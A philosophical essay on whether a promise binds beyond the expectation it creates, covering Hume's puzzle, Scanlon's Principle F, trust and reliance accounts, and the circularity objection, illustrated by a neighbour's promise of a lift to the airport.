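# Whether a promise binds beyond the expectation it creates

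## What is in dispute when a promise is said to bind

A promise is an undertaking by one person, the promisor, to another, the promisee, to do or refrain from doing something. Almost everyone agrees that people ought to keep their promises unless something more pressing intervenes, and philosophers since antiquity have tried to explain why. Much of the disagreement concerns expectation. A promise usually leads the promisee to count on something, and it is wrong to encourage someone to count on you and then let them down, whether or not anyone used the word "promise". Breaking a promise may simply be one instance of that wrong. The rival view is that the promise itself binds, whatever the promisee came to expect.

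### A lift to the airport

Suppose Ruth promises her neighbour Daniel that she will drive him to the airport at six on Friday morning. She now has a promissory obligation, an obligation to do what she has promised. Before she spoke, she could have slept through Friday morning without wronging anybody. The word "promise" is not essential. In *Promises, Offers, Requests, Agreements*, de Kenessey (2023) observes that someone who offers to collect a friend from the airport takes on much the same obligation as someone who promises to, once the friend accepts.

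The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) identifies several ways in which this obligation differs from most others. Ruth has a duty not to injure anyone, but she owes the lift to Daniel alone. Philosophers call this a directed obligation, meaning that one person owes it to a particular other person and wrongs that person by failing to meet it. If Ruth stays in bed, Daniel's sister, waiting at the other end of the flight, may be more upset than he is, but the broken promise was still made to Daniel. The obligation is also voluntary, since Ruth did not have to promise anything. And it seems to come directly from her act of promising. If she deliberately dented Daniel's car, she would also owe him something because of a choice she had made, but only because that choice caused damage. There is no obvious intermediate step of this kind between making a promise and being obligated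 to keep it.

Daniel can cancel the obligation by telling Ruth she no longer has to come, for instance if his brother turns out to be free on Friday. This power of release belongs to the promisee, so Ruth cannot release herself by deciding that she would rather sleep. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes used this feature of promises to argue that people cannot bind themselves by promises to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that "he that can bind, can release", so a person bound only to himself is not bound.

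Making a promise may also require something of Daniel. If Ruth murmurs her promise outside his closed door while he is asleep, most people would say that she has not yet promised him anything. Uptake, a term from Judith Jarvis Thomson, covers whatever the promisee must do or think for a promise to bind, and theorists disagree about how much that is. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which takes effect only if the recipient accepts it or at least does not refuse it. Others require Daniel to believe that Ruth will come, or to make plans around her coming. Seana Shiffrin complains that the belief requirement has become nearly universal, even among philosophers who reject the idea that promises rest on convention. If uptake includes belief, it is true by definition that no promise binds without an expectation.

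### Two senses of "expect"

Two senses of "expect" get mixed up in arguments about promising. Rima Basu separates them with an example in *The Ethics of Expectations*. A teacher can sensibly say that she expects her students to do the reading but does not believe they will, whereas nobody can sensibly say that they expect rain tomorrow but do not believe it will rain. The remark about rain reports a predictive expectation, a belief about what will happen. In the case of promises, this is a belief that someone will do something. The teacher's remark reports a normative expectation, the attitude of holding someone to a standard, which can persist even when one predicts that they will fail to meet it. Basu finds further strands in the idea of expectation, such as the hopes that parents invest in their children.

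Suppose Ruth has promised Daniel a lift, but he knows she is a heavy sleeper. On Thursday night he books a taxi because he thinks she will probably not appear. He therefore does not expect the lift, in the sense of predicting it. He may still hold her to the promise, and if she does sleep in, having booked the taxi does not make his complaint any less apt.

One argument about Ruth's promise seems to settle the matter only if the reader shifts between the two senses of "expect". The argument is that her promise led Daniel to expect a lift, that she disappoints this expectation by staying in bed, and that her obligation was therefore always an obligation not to disappoint it. If "expect" has its normative sense, the first premise is true even on the night of the taxi, but the conclusion explains very little. To expect the lift of Ruth in this sense is roughly to regard her as obliged to provide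 it, so the argument traces her obligation to Daniel's recognition of that obligation. If "expect" has its predictive sense, the conclusion is informative, because we can describe Daniel's beliefs about what Ruth will do without mentioning obligation, and it is easy to see how giving him a false belief of that kind could harm him. But the first premise is then false on the night of the taxi.

Opponents of the argument can cheat in the same way, by reading every mention of expectation normatively and declaring the whole approach circular without addressing the version that concerns prediction.

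The two senses also separate current theories. T. M. Scanlon holds that promisors assure promisees that they will do something. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, agrees that promising consists in giving an assurance, but holds that the assurance is that the normative situation is a certain way. In the lift example, Ruth assures Daniel that she will drive him, on Scanlon's view, whereas on Passi's view she assures him of something about how the two of them now stand morally.

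### Hume's puzzle

The appeal to expectations is largely a response to a difficulty that David Hume put in its classic form in "Of the obligation of promises", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume looks for the act of mind that the words "I promise" express and on which the obligation could depend. He argues that it can't be a resolution, because resolving to do something never obliges anyone by itself. Someone who resolves to go running on Friday can drop the idea without wronging anyone. It can't be a desire either, since people bind themselves to do things they openly have no wish to do. Nor can it be willing the promised action, because that action lies in the future and the will influences only present actions. The only remaining candidate is that the person promising wills the obligation itself.

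Hume thinks this is absurd. On his moral theory, people have an obligation to do something when its omission displeases them in a particular way, so a new obligation would require a new sentiment, and nobody can create a sentiment by willing it. He adds that even if the mind could do this, no natural duty would follow. For Hume, a natural duty needs a motive other than the sense of duty, as a father has affection as a motive to care for his children, and he finds no such motive for keeping promises. He compares promising to transubstantiation and holy orders, where "a certain form of words, along with a certain intention" supposedly transforms an object or a person.

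Hume's challenge also applies to readers who reject his view that morality depends on sentiment. He considers the alternative that morality consists in relations between things, which reason could discover. A new obligation would then need a new relation. If Ruth's act of will is supposed to supply that relation, her will has nothing to aim at except its own activity, and the explanation regresses without end. The puzzle can also be stated without either theory. What people owe one another ordinarily changes because something else has changed, as when somebody borrows money or dents a car. The puzzle is how saying words with a certain intention can create an obligation when nothing else in the world seems to be different.

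Hume thought that promises bind, and his argument does not imply otherwise. According to Cohon (2006), it threatens the view that fidelity to promises is a natural virtue and the obligation to keep them a natural duty. Hume's own explanation appeals to human convention.

The intention in the formula is also hard to specify. Hume notes that a man who secretly does not intend to bind himself is still bound by his word, while one who is evidently joking, or who does not understand the words, is not. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, insists that promisors must intend to take on an obligation and must communicate that very intention. This fits the ordinary liar, who deceives by taking on an obligation that she does not plan to meet, better than it fits Hume's man, who privately declines even to be bound. The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah, whom Owens opposes on this point, would require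 only that others could reasonably read the promisor's behaviour as showing an intention to bind herself. Atiyah's test counts Hume's man as bound, but it also allows people to make promises by accident.

One response to the puzzle is that Ruth's words also change what Daniel believes and does. He comes to believe that he has a lift, so he does not book a taxi, and he sets his alarm for half past five. If her obligation comes from these effects, together with a general duty to take care over what one leads others to believe, it is no more mysterious than the obligation she would have if she dented his car.

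### Splitting the question of special status

People who resist this solution often maintain that promissory obligation is something more than a duty about expectations. That claim involves three questions, which can have different answers.

1. Can the obligation exist without the expectation?
2. Where both exist, does the expectation explain the obligation?
3. Does the obligation have features, in particular concerning release, weight and remedy, that a duty about expectations lacks?

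Philosophers use unusual cases, such as the night Daniel books his taxi, to test whether the obligation can exist alone. Liberman (2020) points out that each of the main types of theory captures an important feature of typical promises and can explain why those promises oblige, but that the theories fall short of covering the full range of promises people ought to keep. In the typical case, Ruth means to bind herself, Daniel believes her, he stands to lose if she fails, and both are following a familiar custom. Because all of these features are present at once, we cannot tell from the typical case which of them creates the obligation.

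Two things can always occur together without one explaining the other, so someone could hold that no promise binds without a predictive expectation and still deny that the expectation makes it bind. Daniel, for example, may believe that Ruth will come because he knows that she has bound herself and that she takes such commitments seriously. His belief would then result from her obligation.

Owens compares promises with predictions. In a version of his examples adapted to the lift, Ruth works at the airport and drives there every Friday at six. She tells Daniel that she will almost certainly be going and that he can sensibly plan on a seat, but that she is not promising. On Owens's account, she must not mislead him, must have reasonable grounds for her forecast, and must warn him if things change. If her employer cancels the shift on Thursday, she need only call Daniel to tell him. If she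 had promised, the call alone would not end her obligation. Yet Daniel could be just as confident of the lift in either case, and possibly more so when it depends on Ruth's job than on her resolve. Owens infers that an interest in knowing what others will do cannot be the basis of promissory obligation.

The comparison is strong, but even if Daniel believes the same thing in both cases, Ruth may have brought him to believe it in different ways. A duty concerning expectations might apply only when someone raises them in a particular way. Scanlon's principle of fidelity, Principle F, sets such conditions on when intentionally assuring someone obliges one to perform.

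The question about features is what the obligation is like once it exists. If Ruth's only duty were to keep Daniel from being caught out by a false belief, she could fulfil it by ringing him on Wednesday to cancel, while taxis were still plentiful, and would not need him to release her. Weight concerns how good a reason she must have for staying away, and whether a much more attractive invitation for Friday morning could ever count. Remedy concerns what she owes him afterwards. Suppose that Daniel would have booked a taxi for £40 had Ruth never promised, and that he has to pay £60 for one at the last minute. Ruth would owe him £20 if she had to make good the loss he suffered by relying on her, but £60 if she had to give him the value of the free lift she promised.

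The answers to these questions do not follow automatically from an account of what explains the obligation. A philosopher who derives the obligation from expectation can still say that Daniel can release Ruth, because she assured him of a lift unless he agreed to do without it. Those who think promises can bind without any expectation can accept that the promisee's reliance usually makes a breach worse.

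### The main families of answer

Scanlon's encyclopedia article *Promising* (1998) contrasts philosophers who derive the obligation to keep a promise from a duty to follow the rules of a social practice with those who think a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. A third family of views, with roots in the natural law tradition, returned in the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a fourth, associated mainly with Margaret Gilbert, in which promisor and promisee make a joint commitment.

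On the expectation account, the duty to keep a promise is one case of a general duty to people whose expectations, reliance or trust we have invited. Ruth must drive Daniel because she deliberately got him to count on her.

On the practice account, promissory obligation depends on the social practice of promising and its rules, much as a home run depends on the rules of baseball. Ruth must drive Daniel because the rules require her to do what she promised and because she has a further reason to respect the practice. For John Rawls, the reason to respect it is fairness.

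On the normative power account, promisors can create an obligation directly, by communicating the intention to do so. On this view, Ruth must drive Daniel because she exercised this power. Joseph Raz, Owens and Shiffrin each trace the power to a different human interest.

*A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) makes a related claim about artificial agents. It presents a theory of promises, for both people and machines, that centres on expectation and trust, and it suggests that the special status of promissory obligations is "rather useless in a world of artificial agents". Artificial agents are systems that act with some autonomy, such as network components or programs built on language models.

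## How raising an expectation could create the duty

Expectation accounts answer Hume's puzzle by deriving the duty to keep promises from a duty that people already have. In *Scanlon on Promising*, Pratt (2001) contrasts this strategy with legal orthodoxy, which treats breaking a promise as a distinct kind of wrong that depends on someone having made a binding promise. He notes that many moral philosophers have instead tried to reduce promise-breaking to a wider class of wrongs against people whose expectations one has raised.

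For the reduction to work, the wider duty has to hold whether or not anybody promises, and it has to be strict enough to produce what promises seem to require. These conditions are hard to satisfy together. The duties people readily accept about expectations raised without a promise are fairly lenient, and a duty strict enough to match a promise may just be promissory obligation described differently.

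### Disappointment and its effects

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, were the first to take this approach. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, traces it, with some hesitation, to Jeremy Bentham's "disappointment-prevention principle". By "pain of disappointment", Bentham meant what people feel when they suddenly lose the prospect of an enjoyment they had looked forward to and were almost certain of. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that the common-sense duty of good faith is a duty to meet the expectations one has intentionally raised in others, not to make one's statements come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Jan Narveson and Páll Árdal, who wrote on promises in the 1960s and 1970s, among the consequentialists in this tradition.

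On the simplest version, Ruth's promise matters because it changes what will happen if she stays in bed. Daniel would have been in a taxi by six if she hadn't promised. Instead he is standing on the pavement with his suitcase and may miss his flight. He feels let down, and he and anyone he tells will be slower to count on Ruth again. These effects give her the same sort of reason to get up as she has for not parking across his drive, so the promise creates no new kind of duty.

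This explains why important promises matter more than trivial ones. But adding up the effects can show only that Ruth ought to give the lift, not that she owes it to Daniel in particular. If his sister is more disappointed than he is, her disappointment counts for more in the total. Ruth would also be free to stay in bed whenever that produced slightly more good overall, for instance if she would enjoy the sleep more than Daniel would mind taking a taxi. A consequentialist can also count the damage to trust, which will often make keeping the promise the better choice, though perhaps not if Daniel is forgiving and nobody else finds out.

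Critics including Joseph Raz objected that if promises are only devices for producing expectations, nothing distinguishes promising from advising, warning or threatening. Threats are easier than advice for a consequentialist to distinguish from promises, since someone who expects a beating and does not get one is relieved. But if another neighbour tells Daniel that the 5.40 bus always runs, and it does not come, he is as stranded and as disappointed as if Ruth had failed him. Nobody thinks that this neighbour has broken her word, or that she had to drive him herself. The size of the disappointment cannot explain the difference, so anyone who bases the duty on expectation has to consider how the expectation came about.

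### Duties that a warning can satisfy

T. M. Scanlon's account does this within a moral theory he calls contractualism. On this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject, as a basis for general agreement, would forbid it. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burdens it would place on some individuals with those others would bear without it. Daniel's complaint therefore does not have to outweigh his sister's in an overall total.

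In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon begins with two strangers who share no practice of promising. They stand on opposite banks of a river, and each has a hunting weapon, a spear or a boomerang, that has landed on the other's side. One gets his weapon back by misleading the other into thinking that he will return the favour. Pomona College's course notes, *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), explain that Scanlon thinks this is wrong even without a convention between the strangers. He infers that breaking a promise is wrong for reasons connected with the wrong of misleading people in general. He then proposes four principles, M, D, L and F, of which only F applies specifically to the kind of assurance that promises provide.

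Scanlon's Principle M concerns manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* gives its exact wording. Suppose Ruth gets Daniel to water her plants from Monday to Wednesday by leading him to expect a lift on Friday. Unless there is a special justification, Principle M forbids this if all of the following are true. She does not intend to drive Daniel. He was morally free to water the plants or not, and would not otherwise have done so. He wants the lift and believes that he would not otherwise get it. She can reasonably foresee that he will suffer a significant loss if he waters the plants and she does not drive him.

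Principle M therefore depends on what Ruth intends while she is getting Daniel to act. It does not apply if she means what she says on Monday and changes her mind on Thursday. If she is lying, the principle forbids the lie but does not oblige her to drive him. Once she has lied, she can remove the loss that makes the lie objectionable by telling Daniel the truth before he picks up the watering can, or by paying him what he loses.

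Principle D requires people to take due care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about their conduct when they have good reason to believe that the others would lose significantly by relying on those expectations. Ruth violates D if she sincerely offers the lift without checking whether she is working that morning. She could have satisfied it by looking at her diary or by saying "probably". If she takes care and her plans change anyway, she has not violated it. And if Daniel knows that she will always either tell him in time to book a cheap taxi or pay the difference, he does not stand to lose significantly by relying on her.

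Principle L applies to someone who has intentionally or negligently led another person to expect a certain course of action. If they have good reason to believe that not following it will cause the other person a significant loss, they must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. Driving Daniel to the airport is one such step. Another is ringing him on Wednesday so that he can book the £40 taxi he would have taken anyway. Handing him the extra £20 on Friday morning also counts.

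These three principles are adequate when Ruth merely forecasts that she will be driving to the airport, but they are too weak when she promises. Scanlon shows why with a case he calls the Guilty Secret. A man asks you to promise not to repeat a story that would embarrass him. He would have done nothing differently if you had refused, so he has lost nothing by relying on you, and warning him that you are about to tell the story would not help him. Yet if you promised, it seems wrong to tell it.

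On Scanlon's view, the man wanted assurance. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, illustrates its value with a mother who asks one of her children to promise to look out for a younger brother during seven days abroad. She would like to stop worrying, but mainly she wants the boy to come to no harm. If only peace of mind mattered, a soothing lie would do just as well. Scanlon includes both reasons in the value of assurance and treats the wish for what was promised to actually happen as primary.

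### The conditions of Principle F

Scanlon's Principle F protects this value. It has six conditions, which work as follows in the case of the lift.

1. Ruth voluntarily and intentionally leads Daniel to expect that she will drive him unless he agrees to her not doing so. If he only overhears her through the wall, telling a friend that she will be driving to the airport, he may form a similar expectation, but she did not set out to give it to him.
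2. She knows that he wants to be assured of this. If Daniel has made it plain that he would rather take the train, her insisting on the lift creates no obligation under F.
3. She acts with the aim of assuring him and has good reason to believe that she has succeeded. If he laughs and says he will believe it when he sees the car, she lacks that reason.
4. He knows that she has these beliefs and intentions. Suppose that Ruth, instead of speaking to Daniel, leaves a note in her window that reads "Daniel, airport, 6 a.m.", hoping to put his mind at rest. He sees it and stops worrying, but he thinks she left it there by accident, so he does not know that she was trying to reassure him.
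5. She intends him to know this, and knows that he does. Perhaps Daniel guesses that the note was for his benefit, but Ruth wanted it to look accidental and believes that the trick worked.
6. He knows that she has this knowledge and intent. Perhaps Ruth hoped all along that he would see through the note, and from behind her curtain she saw him smile at it, but he has no idea that she was watching.

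When all six conditions hold, Ruth must drive Daniel unless he consents to her not doing so or she has a special justification. An ordinary face-to-face promise easily satisfies the conditions about knowledge, because once Ruth says she will come and Daniel thanks her, everything is in the open between them. Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, take the mutual knowledge to continue without end (she knows that he knows that she knows, and so on), although F's wording stops earlier.

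Scanlon revised the principle in 2001. The later version also requires that promisors be free of objectionable constraint and that they adequately understand their situation, or be able to understand it. An offer that Ruth makes at knifepoint does not bind her. Lewinsohn finds five kinds of special justification in Scanlon's discussion, which concern immoral acts, emergencies, threats, paternalism and permission. Ruth has a justification if she has to take her child to hospital at five on Friday morning, but a better invitation for Friday fits none of the five kinds.

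F departs from common opinion in at least two ways, by requiring the promisee to want assurance and to believe the promisor before a promise can bind. According to the encyclopedia's notes on contract law, everyday morality and contract law require neither. Scanlon accepts both departures. The belief requirement creates difficulties for a person whose word nobody trusts any more, such as the friend in Scanlon's own example of the Profligate Pal. Encarnacion (2024) objects in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* that Scanlon's approach wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises at all.

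The strategy depends on F not containing the word "promise". In *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, van Roojen explains that F can oblige people who have not promised anything, and that promising is a way of using F to give the assurance that brings the principle into force. Scanlon suggests that "I promise to be there at ten o'clock to help you" has the same effect as "I will be there at ten o'clock to help you. Trust me." With either sentence, the speaker claims to intend to come, openly tries to get the listener to believe this when it matters to the listener, and indicates that she takes seriously the fact that it would now be wrong not to turn up. Critics find this circular because the obligation is supposed to give the listener a reason for confidence, but seems to arise only if the listener already has one.

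### The case against rejecting it

Scanlon still has to show that nobody could reasonably reject F. Thomsen reconstructs the argument as a comparison of burdens. Without F, people in Daniel's position could get only due care, a warning or compensation from those who assure them, but they want certain things to happen. With F, they can feel confident, and the things they want are more likely to happen. Scanlon later added that promisors benefit too, because a firm assurance is worth more to the people they bargain with.

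The burden on people in Ruth's position is small by comparison. F still allows them to make plans and mention them to others. If Ruth wants to keep her Friday open, she only has to say, "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." Since she can avoid the obligation so easily, and Daniel has strong reasons for wanting assurance, she cannot reasonably reject the principle.

F requires performance, while the other principles allow a warning or compensation. Scanlon defends this by arguing that it is reasonable to want a principle this strong, under which a warning is not always enough, even when it comes before the promisee has made any further decision. The Guilty Secret supports him. So does the idea that assurance is mainly about wanting something to happen, since ringing Daniel on Wednesday corrects his belief but does not get him a lift.

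A critic might propose a milder rule, under which people who give assurances must either perform or give ample notice, unless they have said that they will perform whatever happens. Promisees who wanted the stricter assurance could ask for it, which is no harder than adding a caveat is for Ruth. So the ease of adding a caveat does not by itself show that F is better than the milder rule. Scanlon can reply that F applies only to people who have already given the stricter assurance. Ruth has to lead Daniel to expect that she will come *unless he consents* to her staying away, which conveys that her own change of mind will not be enough. This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the "unless he consents" clause, which is easy to overlook. If Ruth led Daniel to expect only that she would come unless her plans changed, the argument would give him no claim to more than notice.

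F explains better than the consequentialist accounts why Ruth owes the lift to Daniel. According to van Roojen, when someone gives an assurance, the central interests are those of the person who gives it and the person who wants it. If Ruth stays in bed, it presumably suits her, so she has nothing to complain about. Daniel's interests are the ones likely to have suffered, because he would probably have been willing to release her if she had taken them into account. His sister is not a party to the transaction. Margaret Gilbert, however, argues that satisfying the conditions of F does not create an obligation owed to the promisee, though she leaves open that it may create some other sort of obligation.

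### Inviting reliance and inviting trust

Scanlon's account requires relatively little of Daniel, who has to want the assurance and believe it. Patterson (1992) objected in *The value of a promise* that Scanlon had built his theory on both expectation and reliance, which Patterson considered incommensurable. The objection applies more to M, D and L, which concern losses people suffer by relying on an expectation, than to F, which does not mention reliance. Other philosophers have based promissory obligation on reliance or trust.

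Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor. Relying on someone in this sense means making plans on the basis that she will do something, as Daniel does when he decides not to book a taxi. Commentators disagree about what Thomson requires of the promisee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her as holding that the promisee must actually suffer a loss, whereas Friedrich and Southwood take her to hold that the promisee need only accept the invitation, or at least not reject it. If a loss is necessary, Ruth does no wrong by withdrawing on the evening of the promise, before Daniel has given anything up. Friedrich and Southwood regard this as a serious fault in any account that requires actual reliance, because nobody would then do wrong by breaking a promise on which the promisee had not yet acted.

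They propose instead that a promisor invites the promisee to trust her. Their main example is Albert, who has been unfaithful to his wife Berta and promises to be faithful from now on. To trust him to be faithful, Berta must have some faith in his character. If she expects him to be faithful only because adultery carries the death penalty, or because she owns the house, she predicts his fidelity without trusting him. His fidelity must also matter to her. When Albert makes the promise, he recognises that it matters to her and invites her to have this faith in him. If she accepts (or perhaps just doesn't refuse), he has an obligation not to betray the trust he has invited.

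The idea of betrayal explains why a warning is not enough. If Albert tells Berta in advance that he has decided to have another affair, or offers to make it up to her afterwards, he has not lived up to the trust he invited, because he invited her to trust him to be faithful. The trust account also explains why a mafia boss who tells an informant "I promise that I'll make you regret this" has made a threat, not a promise. He is indifferent to what matters to the informant and is not inviting his trust.

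The three accounts imply different verdicts on another of Friedrich and Southwood's cases. Two felons on death row can escape only with each other's help. Each invites the other to rely on him, and each accepts, because both can see that their interests coincide. Neither cares about the other's character. Before either has acted in reliance on the plan, one of them changes his mind and tells the other. We can assume that both convictions were unjust, so that Scanlon's exception for immoral acts does not apply.

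If the felons openly gave each other the assurance both wanted, Principle F requires the one who backs out to help unless the other releases him. On Thomson's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the one who backs out does no wrong, because the other has not yet lost anything by relying on him. On the trust account, he never had a promissory obligation, because nobody invited any trust. Friedrich and Southwood accept that the felons had some obligation to each other but think the warning dissolves it. They take Thomson to hold that an accepted invitation is enough, so they regard the case as a counterexample to her view.

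Their verdict is open to dispute. The man left in his cell has lost his only way out, and he might well say that the other had given his word. Scanlon could also deny that F applies. Each felon expects the other to help because helping is in the other's interest, and that is not obviously the same as expecting him to help *unless released*.

Friedrich and Southwood accept a drawback of the trust account. If people are all purely self-interested and know it, they cannot make promises to one another, because none of them can sincerely invite trust. Hume's farmers, who need each other's help with the harvest, could not promise it if each knew that the other cared only about his own crops.

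The appeal to trust also moves the account some way from predictive expectation. When Albert asks Berta to trust him, she may reply that she is not convinced he will change but will give him one last chance. In Friedrich and Southwood's view, she has accepted his invitation even though she does not believe that he will be faithful. They suggest either that trust is a feeling that does not require belief, or that she is giving him an opportunity to earn her trust. They distinguish this kind of trust from simply believing what someone says about her plans, and describe inviting it as allowing the other person, in a sense, to "hold one to certain standards of good character". This is close to a normative expectation. The more the invitation consists in allowing Berta to hold Albert to a standard, the less clear it is that his obligation comes from raising an expectation rather than simply from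 binding himself.

### Promise-breaking as misleading

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elinor Mason's 2005 article on Scanlon argues that promises are just one way of inducing someone to trust, and that the harm of breaking one is exactly the harm of misleading, which a liar might equally cause. On this view, people have a duty not to mislead others, and promising is one of many ways they can come to violate it. Raz and other critics complain that expectation accounts cannot tell promising apart from other ways of influencing what people expect, but Mason welcomes a version of that result.

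This position is simple and works well for lying promises. If Ruth never meant to come, the wrong she does Daniel is much the same whether she said "I promise" or merely described her Friday plans in convincing detail. The position works less well for an honest promisor who changes her mind. Suppose Ruth meant to come when she said so, but decides on Wednesday that she would rather sleep. She told Daniel the truth about her intention, and his belief that she will come will turn out false only because she will stay in bed. Mason could count this as misleading Daniel too. But Ruth can avoid misleading him by ringing to cancel, and he would then be left without a lift even though he had not released her from her promise.

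If breaking a promise is nothing more than misleading someone, promisors may withdraw as long as they give enough notice. Someone could accept this and conclude that people exaggerate how strictly promises bind. Many casual arrangements do seem to allow withdrawal with notice. But accepting this for all promises would considerably revise the ordinary view, on which Ruth's call is at best a request that Daniel release her.

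Scanlon shares only part of Mason's position. He agrees that promising is one of several ways of giving assurance, and that a principle which does not mention promises explains why they bind. But he thinks the duty is more than a duty not to mislead. Principle F still requires Ruth to drive Daniel after she has warned him, which a duty not to deceive would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can make Scanlon seem closer to Mason, because it says that he derives promissory obligations from duties not to manipulate others unfairly, and that he regards breaking a promise as "tantamount to deceiving" the promisee. If that were his whole theory, Ruth's call on Wednesday would be enough to meet her duty.

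Scanlon therefore cannot justify the demand for performance by appealing to the wrong of misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on contract law make this objection, which resembles one by Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace. Duties not to manipulate (M) and to take due care (D) cannot explain why an honest and careful promisor may not change her mind when circumstances change. But Scanlon rests his case for the principle of fidelity (F) on the value of assurance, and he uses the weaker principles, M and D, mainly to explain why promisees have reason to believe promisors. The objection would be decisive if he had instead deduced F from M and D.

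The value of assurance must therefore explain why Ruth has to keep her promise. Daniel has good reason to want the lift, but he has just as much reason when Ruth only forecasts that she will be driving to the airport, and then she owes him no more than care and a warning. If her promise gives him something more that he has reason to value, it is that she will come unless he agrees otherwise. This looks like an interest in some control over what Ruth does, and even a perfectly accurate belief about her plans would not give him that control.

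## The circularity objection and the appeal to a shared practice

An expectation account has to explain why Daniel expects the lift as well as why Ruth must provide it. Sometimes the expectation is easy to explain. Passi describes someone who wants to assure a buyer that he will sell her his horse. He can tell her that he needs the money and has already turned away five other people, which gives her good grounds for expecting the sale whether or not he is obligated to go through with it. But people often make promises because they have no such reasons to offer. Ruth gains nothing from a trip to the airport and would rather sleep. If Daniel is confident that she will come, the natural explanation is that her promise gives her an obligation and she takes her obligations seriously. An expectation account has trouble using this explanation.

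1. Ruth has an obligation to drive Daniel only if he expects her to.
2. She has no other strong motive for driving him, so Daniel has reason to expect the lift only if he believes that she has an obligation to provide it.
3. He therefore has reason to form the expectation only if he believes that Ruth already has the obligation which his expectation is supposed to create.
4. So the obligation cannot come before the expectation, and a reasonable expectation cannot come before the obligation.

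H. A. Prichard (1949), G. J. Warnock (1971) and Michael Robins (1976) all raised this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Elizabeth Anscombe also raised it, and Scanlon wrote his reply with her version in mind. Michael Pratt then argued that the reply fails, as did Wallace and Kolodny in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003). Van Roojen, who defends Scanlon, thinks most philosophers now side with the critics.

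In the passage van Roojen quotes, Wallace and Kolodny conclude that if Daniel is to gain assurance by appealing to Principle F, he must first have gained it "by some other means". They can accept that F is true and that it binds people like the seller of the horse, who have other ways of creating an expectation. But they deny that F can explain the ordinary case, in which the promise itself has to create the expectation.

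The word "first" is slightly misleading here. As van Roojen points out, F does not require Daniel to expect the lift before Ruth acquires the obligation, since all the conditions could come to hold at the same moment. The difficulty concerns justification. Wallace and Kolodny ask whether the obligation would survive if both people knew exactly what it depended on. Saying that Daniel might pretend to be confident, or become confident by mistake, would therefore not resolve the difficulty.

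### Two levels of confidence that both fit

A hypothetical example shows how much the objection proves. Suppose Ruth will turn up with probability 0.3 if she has no obligation and 0.9 if she has one. Suppose also that she has an obligation only if Daniel's confidence that she will come is at least 0.6, and that all the other conditions of F hold. Both know all this.

| Daniel's confidence | Does Ruth have an obligation? | Probability that she comes |
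|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |

If Daniel's confidence is 0.5, he is too confident, because someone who is only that confident should expect Ruth to stay in bed. At 0.6 he is not confident enough. His confidence matches the probability it brings about only at 0.3 and 0.9.

The account therefore contains no contradiction. Daniel could be 90 per cent confident in Ruth, in which case his confidence gives her an obligation and her obligation makes him right to be confident. But he could also doubt her, in which case she has no obligation and his doubts are correct. The account gives him no ground for expecting her to keep the promise rather than doubting that she will, because either attitude would prove justified if he had it.

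### What a sincere intention can support

Scanlon's reply, which Thomsen sets out in detail, tries to give Daniel a ground for expecting the lift that does not depend on F. It is wrong to convince someone, or to try to convince them, that you intend to do something when you do not, if the matter is important to them. If Daniel believes that Ruth takes this seriously, he can infer that she would not try to convince him that she intends to drive him unless she had a settled intention to do so. Her intention gives him reason to expect the lift, and F applies only after that. The argument relies on the wrong of misleading people about one's intentions, which exists whether or not Ruth has any obligation to drive Daniel.

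In the numerical example, accepting this reply means raising the probability that Ruth will come even if she has no obligation. If her sincere intention raises it from 0.3 to 0.65, Daniel has reason to be at least 65 per cent confident, which is enough for F to apply, so 0.9 becomes the only level of confidence that fits. But if her intention raises the probability only to 0.5, then 0.5 and 0.9 both fit and the original problem remains. The reply therefore works only if a bare intention can support enough confidence for F to apply.

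Pratt thinks it cannot support the right kind of assurance. In an example Thomsen adapts from him, Jenny asks Tyler for a lift home from work the next day. Tyler says that he fully intends to give her one, but that he might have to leave early and is not entirely committed. Jenny can be certain that he is sincere, but he has plainly not given her the assurance that a promise gives. To do that, he would have to convey that he owes it to her to stick to his intention.

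Scanlon can reply that F applies only if Tyler has led Jenny to expect a lift *unless she consents* to his not giving her one, and that he has not done so. Pratt answers that Jenny could form this expectation only by supposing that Tyler already owes her the lift, because it is hard to see what else would give him a reason that her consent could remove. If Pratt is right, the account is still circular because of the "unless she consents" clause, on which the case for requiring performance also depended.

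Pratt's answer goes a little too far. If Ruth is driving Daniel out of kindness, her reason disappears when he says he would rather take the train, although she owed him nothing. Consent can therefore remove reasons other than obligations. But a reason based on kindness also weakens when Ruth has slept badly or her car won't start, and Daniel wants to count on her even then. Pratt is right that a merely kind intention does not give him that assurance.

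Wallace and Kolodny ask why anyone should expect the intention to last. According to Thomsen, they argue that if a promisor has no compelling reason behind her intention, she has no reason to stick to it when something else comes up. The compelling reason cannot be F, because the argument would then be circular, and Scanlon does not want it to be a social practice. It would have to be something that mattered to the promisor anyway, such as her own advantage, or a non-moral allegiance, like that of an Eagle Scout who thinks being a Scout requires him to keep his word.

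They use a version of Hume's farmers to show that some promisors have neither. Farmer A wants B's help with the harvest today and offers his own help tomorrow. Both know that once A's corn is in, A will have nothing further to gain. A may be sincere today, but B has little reason to think that his intention will last until tomorrow. Scanlon's other principles do not give B that reason. M and D prohibit creating certain expectations, and L, which requires people to prevent losses, applies only to someone who has already created an expectation.

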